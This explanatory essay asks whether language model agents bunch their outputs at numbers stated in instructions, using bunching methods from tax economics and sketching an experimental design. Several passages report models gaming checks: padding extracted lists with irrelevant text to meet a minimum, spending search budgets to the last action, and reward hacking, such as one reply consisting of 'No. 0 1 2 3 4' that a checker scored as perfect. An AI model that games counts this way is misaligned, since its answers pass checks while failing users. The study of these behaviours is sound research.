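# Do language model agents bunch at numerical thresholds in their instructions?

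## What it means to bunch at a stated number

People often put numbers in their instructions to language models, such as a minimum of 500 words or a maximum of eight searches. Amounts bunch at such a number when more of them fall on or near it than would if the number were absent or set elsewhere. Economists have observed this pattern in people and firms. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) found that the estimated values of public contracts in Colombia cluster in the last five percent below the legal thresholds for small purchases and for tenders, and that far fewer fall just above them. Whether language models do something similar with the numbers in their instructions is an open question.

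A researcher can send the same model the request "Explain how a heat pump works" three times, once as it stands, once with "Write at least 500 words" added, and once with "Write at most 500 words" added. The 500 is a threshold, meaning a number in an instruction that separates acceptable amounts from unacceptable ones. A threshold is a minimum if the output must reach it and a limit (papers also say cap, maximum or ceiling) if the output must not exceed it. The natural amount is what the same model produces on the same task when the request states no number, as in the first version.

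Suppose a model's natural amount is 350 words. Then "at least 500" is binding, because 350 words would violate it, and "at most 500" is slack, because 350 words already satisfies it. For a model that writes 700 words when given no length instruction, the minimum is slack and the limit is binding.

Real models differ by at least that much. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, put 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, to eight models. With no limit in the prompt, mean response length ranged from 181 words for Grok 4 to 441 for Kimi K3. A limit of 200 words therefore binds for Kimi K3 but, on average, not for Grok 4, so nobody can tell from the prompt alone whether the limit binds.

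A natural amount is an average over amounts that vary from answer to answer. In *Analyzing and Modeling LLM Response Lengths with Extreme Value Theory*, Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) fitted statistical curves to 14,301 answers that GPT-4o gave to factual questions with no length instruction. A typical answer ran to a few dozen words, but at an ordinary randomness setting, one in twenty exceeded about 109 words, and the longest reached 680. A limit of 109 words would be binding only for those longer answers.

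### Words, searches and other things to count

Answer length is the easiest amount to count, but the same vocabulary covers work. A language model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and supplies with tools, so that it can act many times before it answers. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, used a simple kind. Each agent gets a question and a small collection of paragraphs, and at every step it either searches, looks up a keyword or finishes with an answer. Anyone can count its searches. The same goes for the items in a list, the sources in a report, the tests that a coding agent runs before it declares a program finished, and tokens, the words and fragments of words in which models read and write. (For the models that Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, tested on photo critiques, 200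 tokens came to roughly 175–190 words.)

Work sessions can also have a typical length when no number is given. *Compiled Agency* (2026) followed coding agents that developed players for computer games, and told none of them a budget or a deadline. On a roguelike dungeon game, 91% of sessions ended at a transcript length characteristic of the model, and changing the game hardly shifted that length. The study offers this only as a description that predicts when sessions end, and does not establish the mechanism. Still, the result makes it reasonable to ask what an agent would have done in a work session if its instructions had contained no number.

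A threshold in an instruction is also different from a cut-off in the software, though the two can easily look alike on a graph. Ghiasvand and colleagues asked for critiques of 50–150 words and separately set the software to stop every critique at 200 tokens. Three wordy models repeatedly reached the cut-off, and one of them, LLaVA-1.6, left 92.1% of its critiques without closing punctuation. On a chart, these models' critique lengths stop abruptly somewhere between 173 and 188 words. Because the software causes that limit, it isn't evidence of how the models respond to a number in a prompt.

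### Why compliance scores miss bunching

Studies of numerical instructions usually measure how often models comply. Bunching is a different quantity, and neither measure can substitute for the other.

A compliance score does not measure how tightly a model's outputs bunch at a stated number. Three hypothetical models might each receive the instruction "at least 500 words" a thousand times. The first always writes between 700 and 900 words, so it complies without bunching at 500. The second always writes between 500 and 510 words, so it complies and bunches very tightly. The third miscounts slightly and always writes between 480 and 499 words, so it never complies, but it bunches nearly as tightly as the second. Their compliance scores are 100%, 100% and 0%, which puts the second and third models at opposite ends of the scale even though they behave similarly.

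Even when a cluster does appear, its meaning depends on where the model started. With 500 as the threshold there are four cases:

| Instruction | Natural amount | Threshold is | A cluster at 500 means that the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 500 words | 350 words | binding | added as little as the rule allowed |
| At most 500 words | 700 words | binding | trimmed as little as the rule allowed |
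| At least 500 words | 700 words | slack | cut an acceptable answer down to the number |
| At most 500 words | 350 words | slack | stretched an acceptable answer up to the number |

When a threshold is binding, the answer has to change, and landing on the threshold may be the smallest change that complies. Any writer that prefers to stay close to its natural length will end up at 500, the nearest permitted length. This still counts as bunching, but obedience and that preference are enough to explain it.

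When a threshold is slack, a model can obey it without changing its behaviour. If amounts still move towards the number from the permitted side, the model is treating the number as a target, whatever the instruction literally says. Amounts can move towards a threshold without bunching at it. In Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's study, for instance, every model wrote more under a 1,000-word limit than under no limit, but all of them stopped well short of 1,000 words. A claim that models treat stated numbers as targets therefore has to rest mainly on slack thresholds. An experiment that tests only binding thresholds can't establish it, however sharp the spike at the number.

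### What goes wrong when a number becomes a target

Padding is the best documented of the possible harms. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) gave models real documents and asked them to list every item of some kind, such as the requests in an email. They also supplied a schema, a formal description of the expected output, which could set a minimum number of entries. One email contains a single question, about how much of their working time the reader spends on a certain matter. When the schema required at least three entries, the model Qwen3.5-9B returned the question, a sentence explaining that the accounting group knows the answer will be a guess, and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

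Barali and Paudel chose that email as an illustration, but the pattern is common. They tested eight open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on documents with fewer true items than the minimum. The share of lists longer than the true count was 34.5% when the instructions gave no number and 55.4% when they gave one. Nearly half of the surplus entries would pass a check that each entry appears in the source document, because the models had mostly copied real text of the wrong kind.

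The opposite harm is work that stops once a count is met. Someone who tells a coding agent to run at least five tests presumably doesn't want it to stop at five when it would otherwise have run twelve. Many of Barali and Paudel's documents come close to this case because they already held at least as many items as the stated minimum. On those documents, stating the minimum shortened lists by 0.15 entries on average, and the share of true items that the models left out barely changed. So there is little sign of early stopping in list extraction, though an average could hide some cases. The result also doesn't cover tests or searches, where each further unit takes an agent more effort than copying out another line.

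Agents can also use up a budget needlessly, simply because they have it. Zhang and colleagues broke their agents' search tool so that it returned only irrelevant paragraphs, and in one condition told the agents they had eight actions. Three small models (seven to eight billion parameters) then gave 51–79% of their answers on the last action. When the researchers doubled the budget, the answers moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth and the number of tool calls roughly doubled, but success did not improve.

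The limit of eight was binding or nearly so, rather than slack, because with no budget in the prompt these agents mostly kept searching until the software stopped them at eight actions. Agents that would otherwise have gone on searching, but obeyed the limit, would also answer on the last permitted action. The agents did waste calls, but it is unclear whether the stated number caused the waste or only determined when it ended.

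All of these harms can hide behind a good score. Zhang and colleagues found that agents who waited for the deadline succeeded about as often as agents that the software forced to answer after five useless results in a row, and for one model more often. Success rates alone could not tell the two ways of stopping apart. Average length can mislead in the same way. When Barali and Paudel moved the number out of the schema and into the sentence, as in "Extract up to k requests", lists became shorter on average, and yet the share that ran past the true count went up, from 34.5% to 42.7%. Long lists had come down towards k while short ones had gone up towards it, and the average recorded only a fall. (The new sentence also replaced the words "List all", so the number may not deserve all the credit.)

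### Training by reward

Part of the reason to expect bunching is how developers train models. A model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it further by reward. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or another model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many thousands of prompts, the model learns to do whatever the scoring favours, including things that nobody meant to favour.

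Numerical instructions suit this kind of training because a few lines of code can check them. A pass/fail reward pays in full when an automatic check succeeds and nothing otherwise. For "at least 500 words" the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1, & \text{words} \ge 500, \\ 0, & \text{words} < 500. \end{cases}$$

If a check requires at least 500 words, an answer of 499 words earns nothing, while answers of 500 and 900 words earn the same reward. When a prompt has several checkable constraints, the reward can be the average of the checks. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied this scheme in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. Counts are an ordinary part of such training material. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) extracted 8,887 checkable constraints from about 5,000 training prompts, and 22% of the constraints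 fixed the number of paragraphs and another 7% concerned the number of words.

The check measures only the count. Yoon and colleagues trained five configurations of small models on rewards of this kind. The models' average score for satisfying constraints rose from 27 to 45 out of 100, while the quality of their answers, which another model rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. The problem also appeared in a much larger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which answered one question well when the question came alone. When the prompt also demanded exactly five numbers, its entire reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the checker gave it full marks. Neither average shows where an amount falls relative to its threshold, so the study is evidence that models can satisfy constraints while giving worse answers, and only indirect evidence of clustering.

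Developers also use rewards that depend on length by degrees. A length penalty is a term that lowers the score as the output grows longer. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, used a version with a free allowance. If N is the number of tokens the agent may write at no cost, and n is the number it actually writes, then a completed solution that works earns

$$R = 1 - \alpha \max\left(0,\ \ln\frac{n}{N}\right),$$

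where α sets how steep the penalty is. The logarithm only rises above zero once n exceeds N, so a solution within the allowance keeps the full reward of 1. With α at 0.1, to pick a value for illustration, a correct solution of twice the allowance would earn about 0.93. A failed attempt earns zero at any length. This reward therefore contains both kinds of incentive, since whether the program works is all or nothing, while the cost of length sets in gradually once the allowance is gone.

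### What researchers have measured so far

Economists' standard measure of a pile like the one in the Colombian contract data is the excess mass, which is how far the share of cases near a threshold exceeds the share expected from the surrounding distribution. Searches of preprint archives and the web in December 2026 found no study that estimates excess mass in the output of language models.

Despite that gap in method, some measurements exist, and Barali and Paudel's come close to filling it. On documents with too few true items, they report the share of lists with exactly k entries, where k is the stated minimum of three or five. With the same documents and models, the share was 5.6% when the prompt contained no number and 35.5% when the schema stated the minimum. That roughly sixfold increase is bunching by any ordinary standard. However, the thresholds were mostly binding, and the models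 were ones that anyone can download. Barali and Paudel warn that closed commercial models may pad less.

Their measure also depends on the amounts being small. A model can easily write a list with exactly three entries, but even a model that always aims for 500 words will hardly ever write exactly 500. To test longer outputs, researchers therefore have to choose how close to the stated number an answer must be to count, and estimate how many answers would have fallen within that range anyway.

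## How tax studies measure excess mass

Tax economists have faced both of these problems. Incomes pile up near certain thresholds in the tax schedule, but hardly anyone can hit a target income exactly, and some people near a threshold would have been there anyway. Economists first saw the piles as a technical complication, because they distorted simple estimates of how people respond to taxes. (This history comes from the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog, which draws on a 2016 review by the economist Henrik Kleven.) Since about 2010, many studies have used the piles themselves to measure that response.

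### Why a kink gathers people at one income

In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) used US tax returns to look for bunching at kinks. A kink is a threshold at which the price of one more unit changes. The start of a higher bracket in an ordinary income tax is a kink, because the higher rate applies only to income above that threshold.

Suppose the tax rate rises from 20% to 40% at an income of $50,000. Workers keep 80 cents of each additional dollar below that threshold and 60 cents above it. A worker at $50,000 who would need at least 70 cents to make earning another dollar worth the effort won't earn more, because the next dollar brings in only 60 cents. They won't earn less either, because they would lose 80 cents to save about 70 cents' worth of effort. Everyone who would need between 60 and 80 cents at that income therefore stays at $50,000. If the rate had stayed at 20%,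 their incomes would have been spread over a range above $50,000.

The width of that range depends on how strongly people respond to tax. Economists express this as an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which income rises when the share of an extra dollar that people keep rises by one percent. In the standard model, a person with earning ability n who faces a constant tax rate t chooses the income

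$$z = n(1-t)^{e},$$

where e is the elasticity. The last person to bunch is the one who would choose exactly $50,000 if the 40% rate applied to every dollar. At a constant 20%, the same person would earn 50,000 × (0.8/0.6)^e. With an elasticity of 0.1 that comes to about $51,460, so everyone who would have earned between $50,000 and $51,460 ends up at $50,000.

The number of people in the spike is then roughly the width of this band multiplied by the number of people per dollar of income who would have been in it. Call the threshold K, the two tax rates t₀ and t₁, the excess number of people B, and the number of people per dollar near K in the absence of the kink h₀. Rearranging gives

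$$e \approx \frac{B/h_0}{K \,\ln\!\left(\dfrac{1-t_0}{1-t_1}\right)}.$$

If the band would otherwise have held two people per dollar of income, the spike contains about 2,900 extra people. An economist can work backwards from that number to an elasticity of about 0.1.

Saez found no bunching at most of the kinks he examined. The exceptions were the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, where incomes bunched clearly but only among the self-employed, and the income where people start to owe tax, where there was some bunching. Saez showed that a simple model of tax evasion could account for the bunching among the self-employed. They may have changed the income they reported rather than how much they worked, and the spike in reported income would look the same in both cases.

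### Estimating the excess

The formula needs h₀, the number of people who would have been near the threshold without the kink, which nobody can observe directly. *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2010) introduced a way to estimate it that many later studies have copied. The paper uses Danish tax records for 1994–2001, with 17.9 million yearly observations of wage earners. Denmark's top tax bracket began at 267,600 kroner in 2000 (about $45,000), where the amount a worker kept from an extra krone fell by about 30%.

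Their procedure runs as follows.

1. Subtract the year's cutoff from each person's taxable income, so that zero always means the cutoff. Count the people in bins 1,000 kroner wide, out to 50,000 kroner on either side.
2. Set aside the 15 bins nearest the cutoff. People can't control their earnings perfectly, so the window has to be wide enough to include those who aimed at the cutoff and narrowly missed.
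3. Fit a smooth curve, in this case a seventh-degree polynomial, to the counts in the remaining bins. Where the curve crosses the empty window, it estimates the counterfactual distribution, meaning the counts that the bins would have held without the kink.
4. Subtract the curve from the actual counts inside the window and add up the differences. The total is the excess number of people.
5. Correct for where those people came from. They left the bins above the cutoff, which makes the counts there too low and the curve too low with them. Chetty and colleagues raised the curve on that side until the area beneath it equalled the actual number of people, recalculating the excess until the answer settled.
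6. Divide the excess by the average height of the curve inside the window. This makes large and small populations comparable.
7. Estimate the error by bootstrapping. Draw at random from the gaps between the actual counts and the fitted curve, use them to build many artificial sets of counts, and repeat the whole calculation on each. The spread of the results is the standard error.

In symbols, with C_j for the number of people in bin j and Z_j for that bin's distance from the cutoff in thousands of kroner, the first fit is

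$$C_j = \sum_{i=0}^{7} \beta_i Z_j^{\,i} + \sum_{i=-7}^{7} \gamma_i \,\mathbf{1}[Z_j = i] + \varepsilon_j .$$

The first sum is the polynomial. The second gives each bin in the window a term of its own, so those bins have no influence on the shape of the curve. If Ĉ_j is the height of the corrected curve in bin j, the normalised excess mass is

$$b = \frac{\sum_{j=-7}^{7} (C_j - \hat C_j)}{\tfrac{1}{15}\sum_{j=-7}^{7} \hat C_j}.$$

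For all Danish wage earners b was 0.81, with a standard error of 0.05. The window therefore held extra people equal to 81% of one ordinary bin. (The records cover the whole population, so the standard error reflects how well the polynomial fits and not the luck of a sample.)

Each bin is 1,000 kroner wide, so 0.81 of a bin is a band of about 810 kroner. The most responsive bunchers therefore gave up about 0.3% of their income. Dividing that by the 30% fall in what they kept of each extra krone (0.36 in logarithms) gives an elasticity of just under 0.01, close to the figure Chetty and colleagues report. This is a tiny response, even though the spike is easy to see on a chart.

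### What a spike can hide

Averages over a whole population conceal large differences between groups. The estimate of b was 1.79 for married women and 0.25 for single men. It was 3.54 for teachers, while for the military it was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Many of the teachers at the cutoff had no tax reason to be there. Workers with large deductions reach the top bracket only at a higher wage, yet the wages of teachers with deductions above 20,000 kroner still clustered at the standard cutoff. Chetty and colleagues attribute this to collective bargaining, in which unions and employers set pay scales to suit the majority and the minority got the same salaries. So a person can be in a spike without having aimed for the threshold.

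The size of the incentive also matters more than the simple formula implies. At a lower bracket cutoff in Denmark, the share of each additional krone that workers kept fell by only about 10%, and b was 0.06. If people had responded as strongly as they did at the top cutoff, b would have been 0.16. Differences between richer and poorer workers don't explain the gap. Chetty and colleagues followed people who were near the top cutoff in one year and near the lower one two years later, and found that their b fell from 0.54 at the top cutoff to 0.06 at the lower one.

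Their explanation is friction, meaning anything that keeps people from making their best choice. For example, finding a job with different hours may be too much trouble for a small tax saving. They calculate that even at the top cutoff, a worker with a fairly high elasticity of 0.5 would lose only about 2% of consumption by ignoring the tax change. They suspect that the true elasticity is roughly ten times what the spike implies.

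Incomes might still have clustered near the cutoff for some unrelated reason. The best evidence against this comes from Denmark, where the cutoff changed every year and, between 1997 and 2001, the spike followed it rather than drifting upwards with inflation or average wages.

Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, describes a cleaner example from Pakistan. Companies there owed the larger of a tax on profits and a tax on turnover. For most firms this created a kink at a profit of 1.43% of turnover, a number with no other significance. In ordinary years b at that point was 4.44. In 2008 the government dropped the turnover tax, and b fell to 0.02. The government restored the tax at its old rate in 2009 and doubled the rate in 2010. The doubling moved the kink to 2.86%, and the spike moved there too, with a b of 2.05. Waseem notes that the estimate of 4.44 is fairly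 sensitive to the choice of window and polynomial. The disappearance and return of the spike are much harder to explain by those choices.

### Notches and the hole beside the spike

At a notch, the total payoff jumps when someone crosses the threshold. Pakistan's personal income tax had many notches because each bracket's rate applied to a person's entire income. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) used records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return there from 2006 to 2008.

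To see how strong the incentive is, suppose the rate is 5% up to an income of 100,000 rupees and 10% above it. Someone who earns 100,000 keeps 95,000. Someone who earns 101,000 keeps only 90,900. Take-home pay doesn't get back to 95,000 until earnings reach about 105,560. Between those two incomes, people work more and take home less than they would at the threshold. Kleven and Waseem call this the region of strictly dominated choice, since no preference between money and leisure could justify being in it. If the rate rises from t to t + Δt at an income of z*, the width of the dominated region is

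$$\Delta z^{D} = \frac{\Delta t \cdot z^{*}}{1 - t - \Delta t}.$$

A notch should therefore produce a spike in the distribution just below the threshold and a hole just above it. The hole normally extends beyond the dominated region because many people won't think it worth the extra work to earn 106,000 rupees when they would take home only slightly more than at 100,000. The hole's width depends on the elasticity.

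The hole is useful because it gives a measure of friction. At a kink, a population that responds strongly but faces a lot of friction can produce exactly the same spike as one that responds weakly and faces none. At a notch the two populations would leave different holes. Without friction the dominated region would be empty, so anyone still in it must be there because of friction. The share of people whom friction holds in place is

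$$a = \frac{\text{people actually in the dominated region}}{\text{people who would be there without the notch}},$$

and dividing the observed spike by 1 − a estimates how large it would be if nothing held anybody back.

Among taxpayers in dominated regions in Pakistan, friction kept about 90% of wage earners and 50–80% of the self-employed from moving. Without friction, the spikes would have been ten times as large for wage earners and two to five times as large for the self-employed. Some of this friction seems to come from ignorance of the rules. People who had filed returns before were less likely to be in a dominated region, but those who had already been in one were more likely to be in one again.

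Even after this correction, the elasticities were modest, at about 0.1–0.3 for the self-employed and less for wage earners. Small elasticities can accompany large spikes because the penalty for crossing a notch is so severe. Even if the elasticity were zero, a notch would produce a spike, since anyone in the dominated region gains by moving back, whereas a kink would not. The height of a spike is therefore a poor guide to how responsive people are unless one also knows the penalty for crossing the threshold.

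A 2008 reform in Pakistan gave wage earners the option of a tax schedule with kinks instead of notches, which allowed a comparison of the two. Where the reform removed a notch, both the spike and the hole vanished. Any bunching at the new kinks was small and not statistically significant.

Estimating the counterfactual takes more care at a notch. Researchers can find the sharp lower edge of the spike by eye, but the hole fades out too gradually for them to see where it ends. The version of the study in Waseem's thesis starts with a narrow window, fits the polynomial, and compares the number of people in the spike with the number missing from the hole. It then raises the top of the window and refits until the two numbers match. This method assumes that everyone in the spike came from the hole, and it can go wrong if the tax also drives people out of the formal economy.

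### Marathon times and round hours

None of these cases shows that people bunch at a number for its own sake, because crossing the threshold always cost them money. Marathon finishing times come much closer to showing this. *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Allen, Dechow and colleagues, 2014) uses 9,524,071 of them, almost all from runners who had no prize money at stake. The minute just before three hours contained 51% more finishers than the minute just after it. At four hours the difference was 30%.

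They also applied the Danish procedure. They took 16 minutes of data around each round time, left out the four minutes before it, fitted a cubic curve to the rest and measured the excess over the curve. They found that 24.6% more runners than expected finished just before three hours, and 47,363 more than expected finished just before four.

These percentages aren't on the same scale as b. Allen and colleagues divided the excess by the number of runners they expected in the whole window, whereas Chetty and colleagues divided it by the number in one average bin. On the marathon scale, the Danish 0.81 would be an excess of about 5%. Excess mass also depends on the width of the window, so a figure means little unless the width is reported with it. When Allen and colleagues shortened the window from four minutes to one, the excess at three hours rose from 24.6% to 33.2% for the same runners.

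Boston Marathon qualifying times, which are also round numbers, don't seem to explain most of the pattern. Three hours hasn't been a qualifying time since 1989. When Allen and colleagues dropped every runner for whom a given round time was a Boston standard, the estimates hardly changed. The largest change was at 3 hours 10 minutes, where the excess fell from 7.2% to 5.0%.

The bunching was just as clear in 3,268 races with fewer than 200 finishers, which almost certainly had none of the pacemakers that many big races provide for round times. In large races, people cross the starting line many minutes apart, and the bunching was in each runner's own time rather than the official clock time. Among runners who started at least two minutes late, the excess at four hours was 12.6% by their own time and 1.0% by the clock.

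The most convincing evidence that runners try harder when a round time is within reach comes from the last 2.195 kilometres, where most runners slow down. Runners on course to finish close to four hours slowed by 6–8%, compared with 8–11% for runners whose projected time was further from four hours in either direction. About 35% of runners who were right on target for a round time sped up, compared with about 25% of the others.

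Allen and colleagues conclude that round times act as goals. In a survey they cite, 86% of marathon runners had a target time, and about half of those targets were multiples of 30 minutes. Falling short of a goal may feel like a loss, which their model treats as a kink in the runner's own preferences, or reaching it may bring a burst of satisfaction, which the model treats as a notch. Either can reproduce the observed pattern. Some runners may respond to the round number just because they care how their time will sound to their friends.

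### Can a spike reveal the strength of the response?

A serious weakness of the elasticity formula is that it requires the number of people who would have been in the band just above the threshold. That number can't be observed because those people have moved. Fitting a curve to the counts in neighbouring bands replaces the missing number with an assumption.

Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, pressed this objection. The paper first circulated under a blunter title, *The Bunching Estimator Cannot Identify the Taxable Income Elasticity*. Returning to the kink at $50,000, suppose that an economist finds 3,000 extra people there. Any of the following would account for them:

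| People per dollar of income in the band, without the kink | Width of the band | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $150 | 0.01 |
| 2 | $1,500 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | $15,000 | 0.91 |

In the top row, people hardly respond to tax, but very many happened to have incomes just above $50,000. In the bottom row, they respond very strongly, but few had incomes in that range. Every row is consistent with the same chart, and a larger sample would not help choose between them. Goff makes the general point in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* that, without some assumption about the missing part of the distribution, the data at a kink are compatible with any positive elasticity.

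The objection applies mainly to the size of the response. To conclude that there is some response, we need only assume that the distribution would have been smooth without the threshold. This weaker assumption can also fail, especially at round numbers. Kleven and Waseem had to account for round numbers separately, because people who report their own incomes tend to round them, and a rounded income can land on a tax threshold by coincidence.

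Goff also criticizes the standard polynomial method. Data far from the threshold can almost entirely determine the shape of a high-degree polynomial, so its path through the window may have little to do with nearby incomes. The correction for where bunchers came from is also logically inconsistent. It assumes that the higher tax scales down the whole distribution above the threshold by a fixed proportion. Usually only the tax changes at the threshold, so the same proportion should apply below it. But if anyone bunches, the proportion must be less than one above the threshold and greater than one below it, so it can't be the same on both sides. Goff accepts that the method can be repaired, but the repaired version still relies on the polynomial.

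One reply to the critique is to report a range of elasticities instead of a single number, as Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2023) do. The researcher assumes a limit on how steeply the missing part of the distribution can rise or fall. This assumption implies a minimum and maximum width for the band that the people in the spike came from, which bounds the elasticity on both sides. Allowing steeper slopes makes the range wider and less informative.

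Goff prefers assumptions about the general shape of the distribution. If the number of people falls steadily with income across the band, as it often does among high earners, the spike gives a lower bound on the average response but no upper bound. To get both, Goff assumes bi-log-concavity. Roughly, this means that the number of people at each income can't fall too fast relative to the number above that income, or rise too fast relative to the number below it. A researcher can check the assumption on a comparison distribution, such as incomes from before the threshold existed.

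Goff tried this on 27 published bunching studies, two thirds of which included a comparison distribution. The assumption usually held, but it failed in a substantial minority of cases. The violations were often small and occurred mainly where people were choosing something other than an amount of money, so the assumption may be less reliable for word counts than for incomes.

Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) studied self-employed Norwegians, whose incomes bunch clearly at a kink, and found that the ranges were often narrow even under weak assumptions. They concluded that the tax does little economic damage because the responses were small. Bunching can therefore still be used to measure responses despite the critique, but researchers have to state and defend their assumptions.

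Some questions can be answered from the excess mass without estimating an elasticity. The economist Moore proposes using the bunching at a bracket threshold directly to predict what a government would gain or lose by moving that threshold. Whether language model agents choose amounts that cluster at a number in their instructions is another such question. Answering it still requires a credible counterfactual, which an experimenter can produce by running the same task without the number.

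## Designing a bunching test for language models

A researcher can measure the counterfactual distribution directly by giving a language model the same task with the threshold removed or changed, then counting the outputs. Economists can't do this with tax data because they can't rerun a tax year under a different law.

### What carries over from tax studies

Most of the tax procedure still works, with shares of outputs in place of numbers of people. For a minimum of T words and a window w words wide, the excess mass is

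$$E = \Pr(T \le Y < T+w \mid \text{minimum } T) - \Pr(T \le Y < T+w \mid \text{no number}),$$

where Y is the length of an answer. (For a limit, the window lies just below T instead.) Both terms are shares of runs that anyone can count, so the researcher needs neither a polynomial nor an assumption about a missing stretch of the distribution. Such assumptions matter a good deal in tax research. When Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2022), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, went back to American tax returns, the usual assumption gave self-employed married people an elasticity of 0.77, while a weaker one allowed values as low as 0.48.

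The elasticity can't be calculated for a language model, because the calculation requires a known change in price at the threshold. Nobody knows how a model's incentive to stop writing differs between the 499th word and the 501st, or whether a model has anything like such an incentive. A developer who had trained a model with a length penalty would know the size of that penalty, but it is only one of many influences on the finished model. Excess mass in model output therefore describes only behaviour. A spike twice as high in one model as in another doesn't show that the first model is twice as sensitive to some incentive.

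Kleven and Waseem's correction for friction doesn't carry over either, since it relies on a range of incomes that nobody would choose if they could adjust freely. When a model asked for "at least 500" words writes 490, it may have miscounted or given the instruction little weight, and we can't tell which from the length alone.

### Choosing the tasks and the numbers

The experiment needs tasks that have no obviously correct length, such as explaining how a heat pump works. Before choosing any thresholds, the researcher runs each task perhaps 20 times on each model with no number in the instructions. These pilot runs show how long the answers naturally are, and a threshold well outside that range is clearly binding or clearly slack. The counterfactual should come from fresh runs without a number, because if a task's pilot answers happened to be long, comparing against them would make the threshold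 seem to shorten answers even if it had no effect.

Suppose a model's answers to the heat pump question run from 600 to 800 words. Then two numbers, 500 and 900, are enough to produce every case.

| Wording | 500 is | 900 is |
|---|---|---|
| At least | slack | binding |
| At most | binding | slack |
| Between 500 and 900 | slack | slack |
| Exactly | binding | binding |

The slack cells matter most because answers there would already satisfy the threshold without moving, so the need to comply can't explain why they gather at the number. The range tests both ends at once and shows at which end more answers gather.

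The "exactly" row is a benchmark for how accurately the model can hit a word count. If only 40% of answers to "exactly 500 words" land between 475 and 524, a model that treated "at least 500" as an exact target could hardly put more than 40% there. The researcher can divide the excess mass under "at least" by the excess mass under "exactly", using the same window for both. A ratio near zero means that answers do not bunch at the minimum, and a ratio near one means that they bunch there about as much as at an exact target.

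The researcher should assign thresholds to tasks at random. People who choose their own thresholds tend to ask for 500 words when 500 words suits the task, so in ordinary chat logs, answers would cluster near the requested number even if models ignored it. About half of the thresholds should be round and half not. For instance, 500 could be paired with 487.

A comparison with no number isn't quite enough, because any mention of length may change how a model approaches the task. In Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's study, for instance, the slack limit of 1,000 words raised the models' mean answer lengths by factors of 1.4 to 2.1. A general shift like that can raise or lower the share of answers in a window without any attraction to the number.

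A second comparison deals with this by moving the threshold. To test the window from 500 to 524, the researcher can compare "at least 500" with "at least 400". Both instructions set a minimum, but only the first puts the threshold at the start of that window. The comparison minimum has to be lower, because a model that obeyed "at least 600" would leave the window empty whether or not it bunched. When the instruction sets a maximum, the comparison number has to be higher. If the cluster sits just above 400 under one instruction and just above 500 under the other, it moves with the threshold, as the Danish spike moved with the tax bracket and the last-minute answers moved when Zhang and colleagues doubled their agents' search budget.

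### Wording, repetition and decisions made in advance

Small changes in the phrasing of a numerical instruction can have a large effect on how often models comply. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, gave models 100 short tasks that each required an exact number of words between 5 and 12, and varied only the phrasing of that requirement. Eleven models complied 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" and 28.9% of the time with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". In a test with nine models, an affirmative sentence that put the number at the end also lowered compliance, from 54.9% to 36.7%.

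The phrasing also changed the direction of the errors. "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" produced mostly answers under N words, while other phrasings produced errors in both directions. So phrasing could move a spike as well as flatten it. A bunching test should put "at least" and "at most" in otherwise identical sentences and repeat the test with several phrasings of each.

A single run per task also reveals very little, because the same agent can need more messages on one attempt than on another. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) tested agents on summarising clinical evidence, and the software stopped each run after 40 messages. It cut off 42 runs by the three agents that reached this cap most often. When the researchers repeated those runs with a cap of 80, 15 of the 42 finished within 40 messages, 20 finished with more than 40, and 7 hit the new cap. Ten runs of each task under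 each instruction would be a reasonable start, with more for the instruction without a number, since many comparisons depend on it.

The randomness setting should be the same in every run. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes et al., 2025) found that more randomness left the average length of summaries stable but made the lengths for any one document more variable. That added variation would flatten a spike. Shuffling the order of the runs also helps, because companies sometimes update a model without changing its name.

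The researcher should fix the window, the rule for counting words and the main comparisons before the main runs begin. The chosen measure may still be flawed. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a measure of whether agents stop searching in response to useless results. A simulated agent that stopped based only on how long it had been searching could score +0.5 on it, when a sound measure would have given about zero. They replaced the measure and tested the new one on 300 fresh questions. In a bunching study, the researcher can easily run the same check by simulating answers from a model that ignores the number, running the full calculation on them, and seeing whether the excess mass is close to zero.

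### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Models A and B each produce 1,000 answers to a set of tasks with no number in the prompt and another 1,000 with "at least 500 words" added. The window runs from 500 to 524 words. Without the minimum, the two models' answers have the same distribution of lengths.

| | Below 500 words | 500–524 words | 525 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|
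| Either model, no minimum | 30% | 4% | 66% |
| Model A, at least 500 | 2% | 16% | 82% |
| Model B, at least 500 | 2% | 60% | 38% |

Both models comply 98% of the time, so their compliance scores are the same. An ordinary window of this width holds 4% of answers, so the excess mass is 16 − 4 = 12 percentage points for model A and 60 − 4 = 56 points for model B. Dividing each by 4 points gives an excess of 3 bin widths for A and 14 for B. The Danish figure of 0.81 is in the same kind of unit, but with bins of 1,000 kroner instead of 25 words.

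The other two columns give some idea of where the extra answers came from.

| Change in share | Below 500 words | 500–524 words | 525 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −28 points | +12 points | +16 points |
| Model B | −28 points | +56 points | −28 points |

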